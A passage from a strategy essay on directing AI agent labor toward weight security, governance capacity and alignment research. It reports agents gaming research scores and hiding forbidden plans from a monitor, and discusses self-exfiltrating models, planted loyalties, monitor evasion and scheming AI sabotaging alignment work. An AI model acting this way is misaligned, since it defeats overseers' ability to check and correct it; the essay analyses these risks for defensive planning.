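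The draft's insider threats also include a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues say that defenses against such a model overlap substantially with defenses against states, though they leave the measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions. Labor devoted to weight security therefore also provides some protection against misalignment.

### What AI security engineering can do

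Auditing code is the easiest place to start. According to Nevo, the largest developers' codebases run to billions of lines, far more than people could review closely. An AI company owns most of its code, so it can fix the flaws an audit finds there without waiting for volunteer maintainers. It would still depend on other people to fix flaws in outside components.

Agents can also reduce the amount of software with access to the weights. They can trace which programs need access, remove the others, and write small replacements that do one job each. Every program with access gives attackers another possible way in, but engineers with product deadlines tend to put off this tedious work.

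Mathematically proving software correct is practical if the system is small enough. Judging by the effort that seL4 took, nobody will soon prove a billion lines correct, but agents might prove the few thousand lines that release decryption keys or limit outgoing data. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* observes that an ideal defender's system would have no flaws that even an ideal attacker could exploit. Real companies also have employees who can be bribed and chips that leak signals, which a proof about software doesn't cover.

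Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, looked beyond software flaws. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, from 2024, he asked what companies could do about insiders if skilled labor were nearly free. He described four measures:

- An AI reads every command that staff enter, blocks the most suspicious ones and flags others for review.
- Staff give up some dangerous powers altogether. An administrator describes a task in English, and an AI with the necessary access carries it out.
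- An AI writes very detailed permissions, so that each person and program can do only what the job requires. Tools for this already exist, but hardly anyone outside the military uses the strictest ones because they are so annoying to set up.
- An AI investigates every odd event on the network, including the many that human staff have no time for.

Monitoring every command could catch a spy even if the monitor is mediocre. If a spy needs 20 suspicious commands to copy the weights and the monitor notices each one only 20% of the time, it will miss all 20 about 1% of the time. This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. A spy who finds a reliable way to fool it may get all 20 commands through. False alarms are the harder problem. If a company's staff enter a million commands a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and someone has to distinguish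 the spy's commands from them.

Anthropic already monitors its own agents automatically on a large scale, so the approach is practical. But that doesn't show how often a monitor would catch a trained spy, and Shlegeris was very unsure how much his measures would reduce the overall risk.

Attackers will also target the AI doing the security work. The draft standard warns that outsiders could plant code designed to mislead AI reviewers, and that the best available defenses are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Shlegeris suggested showing the AI investigator only facts the suspect could not have written, such as when and where data moved. He also noted that a spy gets few chances to practice, because a company can fire anyone it catches on a first attempt. People must be able to trust or check any AI that builds the security meant to contain it.

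### What agents cannot speed up much

Strong protection of weights in use depends on the chips that run them. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to prevent even the computer it is installed in from reading its memory, and to resist attackers who open it up. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers did not design commercial chips to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to influence a chip's design while its makers are still planning it.

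Secure data centers also take a long time to build, and agents can speed up the design but not the construction. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought nobody was likely to build one without government support.

Vetting staff requires legal authority to ask certain questions and people to talk to an applicant's references. The Task Force's draft leaves open whether private companies can do this well enough or whether governments must help. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's estimate from 2024, before AI agents could do much security work, but the agents'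 new skills don't give a company the legal powers of a security service.

The most dangerous model may therefore exist before the protection does. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and notes in its draft that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Nevo proposed starting with small secure facilities that can run models but not train them. These would be test sites for the technology, and could hold a model in an emergency if people discovered that it was dangerous only after training it. A planner who expects a theft within two years should fund one of these before a full-scale center, and use agents to bring ordinary systems up to SL3 in the meantime.

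### How much a thief would gain

Stealing a model is pointless if an equally good one is free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

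Three months is probably near the low end. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months.

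These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Raschka acknowledges. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its products, and open models are three months behind those products, someone who steals the internal model gets a seven-month lead over open models. If open models kept improving at the same pace, they would catch up with the stolen model in seven months.

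The threat from stolen weights doesn't fade if the thief uses the model to build a better one, which takes many chips. A criminal group could run enough copies to attack hospitals, but far fewer than Anthropic's 30,000 agents, so a theft by criminals mainly adds to misuse. A state with large data centers could immediately use the model to develop its successor.

China has developers who could use a stolen model. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven that make formidable open-weight systems. Their existence also limits what security can achieve, because they will keep improving with or without stolen weights.

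Stealing a model already on sale probably would not end the window today, but stealing an unreleased model that could do most AI research might, because each month of lead will contain more progress by then. If research ran at five times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months do now. The case for putting most protective labor on weight theft is therefore weaker now than it will be when research is nearly automated, but work on the chips and buildings needed by then has to start now.

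### Ideas that leak without the weights

Aschenbrenner thought companies needed to protect their research ideas years before their weights. He estimated that the methods American companies were developing could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Ideas are also easy to take. He cited an indictment alleging that a Google employee pasted source code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them without Google noticing at the time.

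He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap is now months, which could be because ideas leaked, as he feared, or because Chinese developers found good methods themselves or learned from American models' answers. We can't tell which from the size of the gap.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates the security of weights and secrets separately, since a company can protect one well and the other badly. Limiting outgoing data, for example, doesn't stop someone from explaining an idea in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways such ideas can get out. It mainly recommends compartmentalization, in which each person learns only the part needed for their job and few people or systems hold a complete idea.

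Stolen ideas usually take longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. Guarding the weights is therefore more urgent if the window is likely to last only a year or so. Over several years the ideas could matter more, since the thief can use them in every later model.

### What security and secrecy cost

Strict security slows research, including protective research. Aschenbrenner argued that a country whose laboratories all work at 90% speed and keep their lead still does better than one that works at full speed and loses everything. In the nine-month example, suppose security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 20% and slows all research by 10%. The company can then expect 73% of the protective labor it would have had with no theft and no slowdown, compared with 53% if it does nothing. But if the slowdown exceeds about a third, the company loses more protective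 labor to security than it saves.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore holds if friction is modest, but the friction from SL5 could be far more than 10%. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Agents may reduce this friction by handling permissions and reviews that would otherwise keep staff waiting.

Secrecy also concentrates power. At the highest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers might work in isolated facilities with limits on travel and communication. If agents did most of the research there, very few people would need to know what the strongest model could do. Those people could use it to take control of a company or a country before anyone outside noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI. Outside evaluators such as METR would see even less than they do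 now, and proposals to govern AI through more open research would be harder to carry out.

Companies can avoid some of this by keeping weights and dangerous methods secret while publishing safety techniques and test results. They could also let vetted inspectors work inside the secure facility, and require one of the two people who approve sensitive actions to come from outside the company. Each extra person with access makes theft a little easier, but a few inspectors would be a small addition to the thousands of people who, by Aschenbrenner's account, had access to the most important secrets in 2024.

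*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) objects to treating AI as a matter of national security at all, arguing that describing it as a decisive weapon in a contest with China helps bring about the race Aschenbrenner fears. This is a fair criticism of Aschenbrenner's language, and a government that accepted all of that language might use its lead to win rather than to improve safety. It is a much weaker objection to securing the weights, because the same security keeps out criminals, and two countries that agreed to pause would each need to know that nobody could steal the models they had set aside.

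## If structural disruption comes first: building governance capacity

Governance capacity is the ability of governments and other institutions to understand, decide, coordinate and enforce in time. A planner who expects structural disruption before the other risks wants to build more of it. AI agents can write forecasts and draft laws, and can build tools for checking whether a rival country keeps its promises, but they can't supply the parliamentary majority needed to pass a law. Their value also depends on the kind of disruption, because the term covers three problems that call for different work.

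### Economic shock, seized power and slow loss of influence

An economic shock occurs when AI takes over paid work faster than people can find other work or governments can replace their income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sketches a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A finance ministry that watched only wages might therefore get little warning. But governments have long experience with the main remedies, such as income support and new taxes, and a country that gets them wrong can usually try again.

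A seizure of power leaves much less room to try again. Coups have always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that AI systems trained to obey without question would remove that check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops the point. A leader might replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Insiders might train a secret loyalty into a model that an army later adopts, or a small group might keep the strongest capabilities to itself.

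Agents can do some of the protective work because it is technical. Finnveden wants developers to list cases in which an AI's usual sources of authority conflict, decide in advance what it should do, and train it accordingly. In one such case, a president might order an AI-run supply system to cut off a court that has just ruled against the government. Agents could write thousands of these cases, test every new model on them, and search training code for signs of a planted loyalty, but people have to decide what the right answers are. Finnveden would also let opposition parties and allied countries audit the AI that governments, armies and police use, so that nobody has to rely on the ruling party's assurances.

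People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps more because these systems need human labor and cooperation. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies might too. Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers. Competition drives this process because firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.

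State support for people who have lost their jobs can backfire, because the state gains leverage over them just as they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. Private wealth may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

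Some scholars question this picture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Public anger over lost jobs might well interrupt that progress. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, argue that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, some officials will keep the power to refuse.

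The three problems also differ in timing. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, but even he placed most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. A group could try to seize power as soon as it has exclusive access to a strong enough model. Agents should therefore work on safeguards against coups first.

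To address a slow loss of human influence, researchers mainly need to start measuring early, because without a baseline nobody can tell later how much has changed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation has become.

### From a question to a decision

Suppose a government is considering emergency payments for people who lose their jobs to AI. The months in this table are invented, and agents speed up only the forecasting and drafting, each by a factor of ten.

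| Step | What agents can do | What people have to decide | Months without agents | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Suggest measurable versions of it | What the payments are for and who qualifies | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | Estimate job losses and the cost of each design | Which forecasts to rely on | 3 | 0.3 |
| Draft and test | Write the rules and hunt for loopholes with simulated claimants | How to trade cost against generosity | 3 | 0.3 |
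| Consult | Sort the responses and draft compromises | Whether the terms are acceptable | 3 | 3 |
| Legislate | Answer members' questions | Whether to pass the law | 5 | 5 |
| Pay and monitor | Build the software and watch job-market data | How to settle appeals and when to stop | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 18 | 12.6 |

The agents do much of the work but save less than a third of the time. Most of the remaining months are for people to object, vote and appeal.

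A legislature can spend those months before the shock, though, by passing a law now that starts payments if employment falls by a set amount within a year. If the payment system is also in place, people would get money within weeks of the shock instead of after a year. Drafting a law with this kind of trigger is therefore a better use of agents than drafting an ordinary law faster. Whoever produces the employment figure could start or block billions in payments, so an independent statistics office should publish it, with agents only preparing the data.

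A less obvious problem with the forecasting step is that many of its predictions can't be checked. If agents predict the effects of three policy designs and the legislature adopts one, nobody learns whether the other two predictions were right. Agents can build a track record on questions like next year's employment rate, but hardly any on which design would work best, which is what the minister most wants to know.

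### How well AI forecasts

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on questions that events eventually settle. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems and ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935) and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

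ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as drawing its questions from prediction markets and databases, shows similar results. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were compared with human scores from a single round in 2024. That is a fair complaint about ForecastBench, but Metaculus uses a live human team, and the gap has closed there too.

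Both tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusted earlier claims of parity because they rested on questions with known answers, which may have leaked to the models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the best models are now close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

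Results from ForecastBench suggest that a ministry official who can look up a prediction market gains little from an AI forecast of the same event. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. It had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, by August, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that none of them reliably beat that price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on one such market in seven months. Both findings can be true, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while forecasters on ForecastBench don't choose their questions.

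Agents would help governments with the thousands of questions that no market covers, such as how many clerks in one region will be out of work by June. No ministry could pay professionals to answer all of these questions, but agents could answer them every week, and officials could score the answers as the results came in.

### Finding terms that people accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind language model, the Habermas Machine, as a mediator. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a public question. The system drafted group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those likely to win the most support. Members then criticized the winning statement and the system revised it.

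Across the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterward. The comparison was fairly easy for the system because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, but the model is also very old.

The larger doubt is whether the result carries over to politics, since the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. A union or an army that would lose power under a compromise can refuse it no matter how well an AI words it, and may gain by holding out. Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. In Finnveden's example for Forethought, someone programs an AI to carry out a commitment, then hands it control. Standard game theory seems to recommend committing to something extreme before the opponent does, which is a terrible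 rule for countries with new weapons. Finding better rules is an open research problem that agents can work on.

### Rules for very fast change

Finnveden worries mainly about the pace of change. If technology advanced 30 times as fast as it does now, a century of inventions would arrive in a little over three years. He suggests norms that governments could adopt beforehand. One would bar any country from starting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, unless most other countries agree or somebody else has already started one. Another would cap growth at five times the 2023 rate. He also proposes a constitutional convention of perhaps 1,000 people, drawn from countries in proportion to population, with a first round lasting a year.

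These ideas depend on each other. At 30 times the normal pace, 30 years' worth of technology would arrive during the delegates' first round of talks, so the convention needs the speed limit or has to meet before the explosion begins. The ban also permits everyone to race once one country has cheated, so its effectiveness depends on how well cheating can be detected.

Drafting such rules now can be worthwhile even if later AI would draft them better. When several arrangements could work and each country's best choice depends on what it expects others to do, an early proposal can become the one that countries expect each other to adopt. Once they have settled on it, they may not switch to a better one.

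In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly, because those depend on how fast people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The 2026 essay announces a research organization, STABL, that will study how institutions should change.

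Kapoor and colleagues reject both the idea that superintelligence will sweep institutions aside and the wish to preserve institutions as they are. When people predict that AI will soon cure most diseases, the common reply is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and then ask whether people could speed up drug testing without making it less safe. An official could ask the same about the 12.6 months in the table.

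They also call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense against AI risks. A planner who can't decide between Finnveden's pace and theirs can still invest in resilience, because backup payment systems and independent statistics offices are useful at either speed. The choice of pace matters more for emergency powers, which make sense if a decade of change will come in months but would otherwise needlessly help would-be autocrats.

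### Plan A and the problem of verification

The most detailed strategy is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Larsen and three colleagues published in July 2026. They call it the least bad plan they know of, and present it as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that would ban rapid AI-driven AI research and require companies to publish what happens in their research data centers. Several companies and countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no single project could dominate. Each side could also destroy the other's newer data centers if the deal failed. Without that last provision, the deal's collapse would be more dangerous the later it came, because a new race would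 start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes how two countries could jointly control AI chips without having to trust each other. The two governments would take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centers, which are hard to hide, then move the chips to sites where both sides' inspectors can monitor the work. By the plan's own estimate, this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

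Verification is probably where AI engineering labor can help governance most directly. Agents can design monitoring devices, attack them and check their software, and a successful test attack is clear evidence of a flaw. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data center. The technology would take one or two years to get ready, and in the scenario a president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, so work on it has to be under way already or start very soon.

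Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it. Since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on chips would fail if open research produced a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. Another commenter replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing. One author added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The reply about secret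 use seems stronger, but it doesn't remove the original danger. The plan tries to slow the discovery of better methods, and its least certain part is whether it can do so while publishing research.

Open research also conflicts with protection against theft. A planner who fears that theft will come first would keep secret the ideas that would be published under Plan A. Before a deal, there is a case for secrecy, since one side's openness helps the other catch up. After a verified deal, the conflict mostly disappears, because letting others catch up is one of the aims.

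Plan A handles the economic shock with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and material living standards are very high. But nearly everyone depends on a payment that the state controls, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Spreading AI among many companies and countries protects people against a monopoly but does much less to protect them against their own government.

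### Whether governments lack analysis or the will to act

More analysis doesn't help if leaders already know what to do but refuse to do it. Astral Codex Ten calls AI forecasters the plan's "excuse" for where the political will comes from. Trusted systems would convince voters and politicians that good policies will work and that the alternatives are terrible. That may be too hopeful, since leaders already ignore many accurate forecasts. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040* suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Persuasion can also backfire. Finnveden worries that people who come to believe in explosive growth will try to achieve it first.

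Political will can appear suddenly. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favors whoever has a plan ready. On that view, agents should produce things that officials could use the week a crisis arrives, such as a tested monitoring device or a complete draft law. More reports on why governments should care about AI would add very little. Most of the work done in preparation will go unused, which is tolerable when it takes only computing time but much less so when it also takes the attention of scarce officials.

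AI is also weaker at the open-ended part of policy. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on other tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A decision about how a society should share the wealth from AI is harder to check than a research paper. Carlsmith also has doubts about relying on diffuse improvements of this kind. Agents are therefore safer to use for checkable work, such as finding contradictions between two laws or holes in an inspection system, than for deciding what a new institution should be.

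### Who supplies the advice

Whoever advises a government gains power over it, even without lying. A model slightly biased toward its maker could rank one policy above another in thousands of answers, none of which would look wrong on its own. Kokotajlo fears that subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it. If the company advising a ministry is also the main target of its rules, better advice may leave the public worse off.

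Using several AI advisers has limited benefit because they may share one model's bias. Alexander describes AI forecasters as usually a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software around it. Adding more advisers doesn't by itself improve accuracy either. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the best ten was almost level with them. Governments should choose advisers by their record, from companies that train their own models, and publish the advisers' scores and the questions they were asked.

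Forecast scores can't reveal a bias on questions that are never resolved. For those questions, the better protection is to give courts, opposition parties and journalists the same tools as the government and enough computing power to use them. Otherwise AI labor could greatly increase what a government can do and leave everyone else less able to stop it.

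## If misalignment comes first: alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and on checking that they do. A planner who expects misalignment before the other risks has a problem, because the AI agents that could do most of this research are systems people don't yet know how to trust. Agents already do some of this research well when a score shows whether they have succeeded, but there is much less evidence about how well they do the rest.

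### Why alignment research needs AI labor

If the safety loop that Carlsmith described can't keep up with the capability loop, people will have to slow AI development down. Suppose, for illustration, that building the next generation of AI takes two years of research at human speed, and that learning to make it safe also takes two years. If agents speed up only the capabilities research, by a factor of ten, the new generation is ready after 2.4 months, when the safety work is a tenth done. The developer would then have to hold the system back for nearly 22 months. If agents also make the safety work four times as fast, which is about what Greenblatt's 0.6 estimate implies, the delay falls to under four months. A company with a one-year lead would still be ahead after the shorter delay, but could lose its lead during the longer one.

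Carlsmith wants restraint as well as AI labor, but worries that a long worldwide pause would be very hard to achieve, which makes the labor more important.

Agents could also harden the world against a misaligned AI that seeks power. They could secure software, watch for AI systems operating without permission, detect attempts to manipulate people, or develop cheap diagnostic tests for new diseases. Carlsmith supports this work but considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. Learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research in very little time, and human researchers are few and slow. Hardening limits what a hostile system can do, but it doesn't give people a stronger system they can safely use for the next round of research.

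Carlsmith doubts that safety efforts should target "backdrop capacity," his term for a civilization's general wealth, health, wisdom and quality of institutions. Improving these affects the risk of losing control only diffusely. He grants that they could make an important difference if AI has time to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. His advice is for people worried about misalignment, whereas a planner who expects structural disruption first has a much more direct reason to improve institutions.

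In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith proposes that the research aim for an "alignment MVP," a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, with "MVP" short for the business term "minimum viable product." This is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the research AI and use it to finish the job much faster. They might instead be able to build only the research AI on their own, and need its help to build the superintelligence.

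By this argument, the research AI is a better first target for alignment than superintelligence. But the argument doesn't show that a company would notice if the research AI it built only seemed safe.

### Why the other portfolios depend on alignment

Cotra described to 80,000 Hours a dilemma between checking all of AI's work and relying on it unchecked. This dilemma applies to every kind of protective work. A misaligned, power-seeking AI would have reason to do poor alignment research, since good research might expose it. It would also have reason to leave a gap in pandemic defenses to exploit later, or to steer a government away from rules that would restrain it. AI must therefore be aligned to some degree before its labor can be used against any of the four risks.

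The amount of labor worth moving to alignment research depends on the chance of sabotage. Suppose a planner has 100 units of AI labor for pandemic defense, with a 10% chance that the agents are secretly making the work worthless. The expected value of the labor is 90 units. If alignment research could halve that chance, it would be worth moving up to about five of the 100 units into that research. If the chance of sabotage were 40%, halving it would be worth up to 25 units.

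So the precondition is a good reason to include some alignment research in every portfolio, but it is not enough by itself to put alignment first. Alignment should get a larger share if sabotaged work does active harm, as a vaccine with a hidden flaw might, and a smaller share if people can check the work. For example, a misaligned agent has little room to cheat in a machine-checked proof, though it has much more when it advises a minister.

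A scheming AI could sabotage alignment research. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies need reliable ways to check AI's work in every field, and so have strong reasons to pay for them. But the AI could do honest work on drugs and chips and sabotage only alignment research. It could also withhold its best ideas, which is harder to detect than a mistake because there is nothing to inspect.

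### What automated researchers have achieved

Much capabilities research succeeds if a number goes up. Much alignment research is closer to ordinary science, in which people judge experiments and check mathematics. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this kind of work. He is less confident about automating conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

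In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested agents on a problem with a clear score. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. As a stand-in for this, a small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. The measure of success is

Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ideal student − teacher)

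Each term is a test score, and the ideal student is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ideal student scores 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing their findings and code, then recovered 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later experiment, the researchers' time would have cost nearly as much as the agents.

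The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had adapted the method badly, and noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

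The agents also gamed the score. For some test questions, they submitted both possible answers and kept whichever scored higher. On the coding task, they ran the programs instead of using the weak teacher's labels to judge them, as they were supposed to. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked them, the agents found new ones. Since the agents could submit as often as they liked, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

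A later experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is closer to the work of making a real model safer. It covered ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying harmful requests hidden in clever wording. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open-weight model, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

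For all ten behaviors, the highest-scoring method also did better than the original model on a test the agents had not been optimizing for. The gains largely held in longer conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because a trick that worked only on those tests would probably have failed here.

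The retrained models may have lost some useful ability. Their instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviors, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method failed the experiment's check only if the loss was clearly larger than chance, which for this test meant a drop of at least about 11 to 13 points. A company selling a model would want a much stricter check.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is still impressive for agents that cost about $4 an hour, and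 it suggests that people should spend their time choosing what to measure.

Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. In the April experiment, giving each agent its own broad direction had helped a great deal, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The later agents were stronger and started from specific proposals instead of broad directions, so it isn't clear which change explains the different result.

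For the safety loop to continue, today's models have to help align stronger successors. Chen and colleagues tried a mild form of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Part of the 65% probably came from alignment training the early version had already received, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit that produced the score.

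A monitor found cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. Most of these agents had retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, but none of those attempts came close to winning. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In all of this work, agents had a score to improve, which made it the easiest kind of alignment research to automate. Agents can't use this approach on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. They would also make slower progress on failures that appear only after days of agent work. At half an hour each, an agent can train 100 versions of a model in about two days. If each version also needed a two-day test, testing them one after another would take 200 days. These results are a good reason to give agents the problems that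 can already be measured, but they are weak evidence that agents could carry out all of Carlsmith's plan.

### Choosing work that pays off within 18 months

Even with cheap AI agents, people have to decide which projects can finish in time to matter. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, used to seek a complete account of how neural networks operate. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

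One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in recent incidents, some of which involved attacks on real computer systems. The new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

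A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to direct obstacles to safe AI, choosing the problems it was best placed to solve.

An 18-month limit makes sense if the window may be short. Suppose the window has an even chance of closing within two years, and the risk of it closing is steady over time. The probability that it is still open is about 59% after 18 months and about 18% after five years. A five-year project would have to be more than three times as valuable as an 18-month one to be worth starting first.

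But five years of human work might take agents one year if most of it is coding and quick experiments, so planners should apply the limit to the date they expect to finish with AI labor. Lindsey's team can also return to the complete account later, when stronger AI may make it easier to produce. Waiting is risky, though, because people may need that account to know whether they can trust the stronger AI.

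### A plan for a company with a short lead

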